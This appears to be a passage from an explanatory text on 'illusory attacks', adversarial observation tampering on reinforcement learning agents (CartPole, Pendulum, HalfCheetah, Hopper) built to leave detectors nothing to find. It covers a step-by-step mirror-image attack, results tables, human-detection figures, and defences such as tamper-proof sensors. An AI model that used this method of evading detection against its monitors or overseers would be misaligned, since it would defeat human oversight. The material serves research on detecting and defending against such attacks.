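Franzmeyer and colleagues designed attacks that leave a detector little or nothing to find. Let τ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …) be everything the victim observes and does in an episode. A perfect illusory attack shows the victim something other than the true states but satisfies

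P_attacked(τ) = P_normal(τ)

for every possible τ. No test based on τ can then do better than guessing, however many episodes it covers. The definition assumes that the victim does not see its rewards during use, since these could reveal the truth.

In CartPole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. A pole that starts out leaning slightly left is as likely as one leaning equally far right, and the attack uses this symmetry:

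1. The attacker shows the victim the mirror image of the true first state.
2. The victim chooses an action, which moves the real cart.
3. The attacker uses a simulator to work out what the same action would have done in the false state, and shows the victim the result.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the episode ends.

In the attack on CartPole, the victim balances a simulated pole while the real one falls over. Franzmeyer and colleagues mention Stuxnet, a computer worm that fed pre-recorded readings to an industrial control panel, as a precedent. The attack needs no training and no knowledge of the victim's weights, but the attacker has to read every action, replace the entire observation at every step and have an accurate simulator.

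A perfect illusory attack is not always possible. If every episode starts in the same state and nothing is random, only the true observations fit the environment's rules. Franzmeyer and colleagues also describe an agent that follows a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what it observes, so the attacker cannot influence it.

*Illusory Attacks* therefore defines a weaker version, in which the KL divergence between the normal and attacked distributions of τ may be at most κ. (The paper calls this limit ε, but it is unrelated to the perturbation budget.) By Pinsker's inequality, no test's detection rate on one episode can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than √(κ/2). With κ = 0.05, a test with 3% false alarms would catch at most 19% of attacked episodes. Evidence still builds up over many episodes, so only κ = 0 protects an attacker indefinitely.

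Computing this divergence for whole episodes is difficult. In practice, the attacker is a neural network that learns to lower the victim's return while keeping each false observation close to the one predicted from the previous false observation and the victim's action. Training this attacker took about twice as long as training an ordinary learned one.

This shortcut checks only one step at a time, so it can leave a trace in longer sequences. Suppose an agent normally passes through B or C with equal probability, then through D, and then reaches E or F with equal probability. An attacker could always show E after B and F after C. Each transition would still have the right frequency, but the probability of this pattern holding by chance in all of ten episodes would be only 1 in 1,024. A detector has to look two steps back to find it. In a robot with many sensors, the number of patterns to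 check grows quickly, and Franzmeyer and colleagues warn that current detectors may need too much data.

### How much damage remained

The automated detector learned from clean episodes and scored how unusual each step was. It raised an alarm when a running total of the scores above the normal average passed a threshold, which was set to give about 3% false alarms. The table gives the victim's return, with the share of episodes flagged in brackets. The ordinary attacker is the learned attacker from Zhang, Chen and colleagues. The ordinary attacker and the approximate illusory attack both had a budget of 0.2 on rescaled observations, but the perfect illusory attack had no budget.

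| Task | No attack | Ordinary learned attacker | Approximate illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3%) | −1387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1205 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2595 (3%) | −1644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 (3%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

Avoiding detection reduced the approximate attack's damage by about a third on three tasks and hardly at all on CartPole. The perfect attack did much less harm on Hopper. This attack is not designed to lower the return, and Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that Hopper's foot moves much the same way whatever the agent observes.

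The detector flagged no HalfCheetah episodes under the approximate attack, fewer than it flagged without an attack. The false observations may have been more regular than real ones, since the attacker learned to make them predictable. If so, a detector that also flagged unusually small prediction errors might catch the attack. Another possible explanation is that the robot moved less.

CartPole gives one point per step until the pole falls, so a return of 9 means the episode lasted about nine steps. Even a perfect detector would have little time to prevent the failure. The perfect illusory attack also ends episodes early, after about 30 steps instead of 500, while the victim still sees an upright pole. An operator who tracks episode length would notice this, because the attack's guarantee of undetectability does not cover when an episode ends.

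Ten graduate students also watched short clips of CartPole and Pendulum and marked those that did not match the normal system. They marked 81% of clips under the ordinary learned attack, 32% of those under the approximate illusory attack and 34% of clean clips, so they could not tell the illusory attack from normal behaviour. The study had few participants and its CartPole clips were only ten frames long, so it gives little evidence of what a trained operator would notice in a longer recording.

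### Sensors that the attacker cannot change

At the budget of 0.2, neither adding noise to the observations nor training against attacks restored much of the lost return. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead recommend "reality feedback", which means protecting some observation channels against tampering and training agents to use them.

One test used CartPole, where the maximum score is 500. When the attacker could not alter the pole readings, an ordinary agent still scored only about 10, but an agent trained against illusory attacks scored 182. When the attacker could not alter the cart readings, the ordinary agent scored 9 and the trained agent scored 16. A sensor the attacker cannot alter therefore helps only if it measures something useful and the agent has learned to rely on it.

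A trusted channel can also expose the attack. In another example, an agent finds its goal using two coloured landmarks, and the attacker shifts both in the same direction. The attacker cannot move the walls in the agent's view, so the distances between walls and landmarks change. An agent that checked these distances could detect the attack and navigate by the walls instead.

### When the world itself has changed

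An attacker who changes the environment leaves the observations true. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their detector only on false observations, so the comparison below relies mostly on the definitions rather than on experiments.

| Change | Unusual first observation? | Later breaks in the usual rules? | Would a trusted second sensor disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False observations that ignore the rules | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
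| Perfect illusory attack | No | No | Yes |
| Object placed before the start | Only if such starts are rare | No | No |
| Object moved during the episode | No | Yes, when it moves | No |
| Altered physics | No | Yes, when the altered property matters | No |

If someone leaves a plate on a kitchen counter before a game of Overcooked starts, every action still has its usual result. The divergence per step is zero, so a consistency check gets no more evidence from a thousand steps than from one. The change can be detected only from the starting scene. The standard game always starts with empty counters, so a check of the first observation would find the plate immediately, even though a cook could have put it there later in the game. A robot that starts work in a busy kitchen sees many different starting scenes, so a plate on the counter would be very weak evidence of an attack.

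Moving an object during the episode breaks the environment's usual dynamics, so LeWorldModel's surprise rises when it jumps, even though the camera shows the object's true position.

Altered physics also produces prediction errors, but only when the agent does something that depends on the altered property. Suppose a car braking hard normally slows by 8 metres per second every second, and oil on the road reduces that deceleration by 10%. After a tenth of a second, the car is moving 0.08 metres per second faster than predicted. If the prediction error normally has a standard deviation of 0.25 metres per second, each braking step provides about 0.05 nats of evidence. Accumulating 5 nats takes about 100 steps, or about four hard stops from 72 kilometres per hour. Driving at a steady speed might provide almost no evidence, so the car could crash at the first stop, before the change is detected.

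The operator could not tell from the alarm whether the cause was oil, rain or a faulty sensor. A trusted second sensor could help. If it disagrees with the first, the agent should stop relying on the first. If both agree, the road has probably changed and the car should slow down. But the car's sensors cannot show whether someone poured the oil deliberately.

When an object causes the agent to fail, monitoring its actions might work better than checking observations against the rules. An Overcooked agent that repeatedly puts down and picks up the same onion produces an unusual sequence of actions, which a detector like that of Tekgul and colleagues could flag. The detector would react the same way if a teammate had left the object there by accident. It would not detect a perfect illusory attack, because the victim's actions are exactly those of a normal episode.
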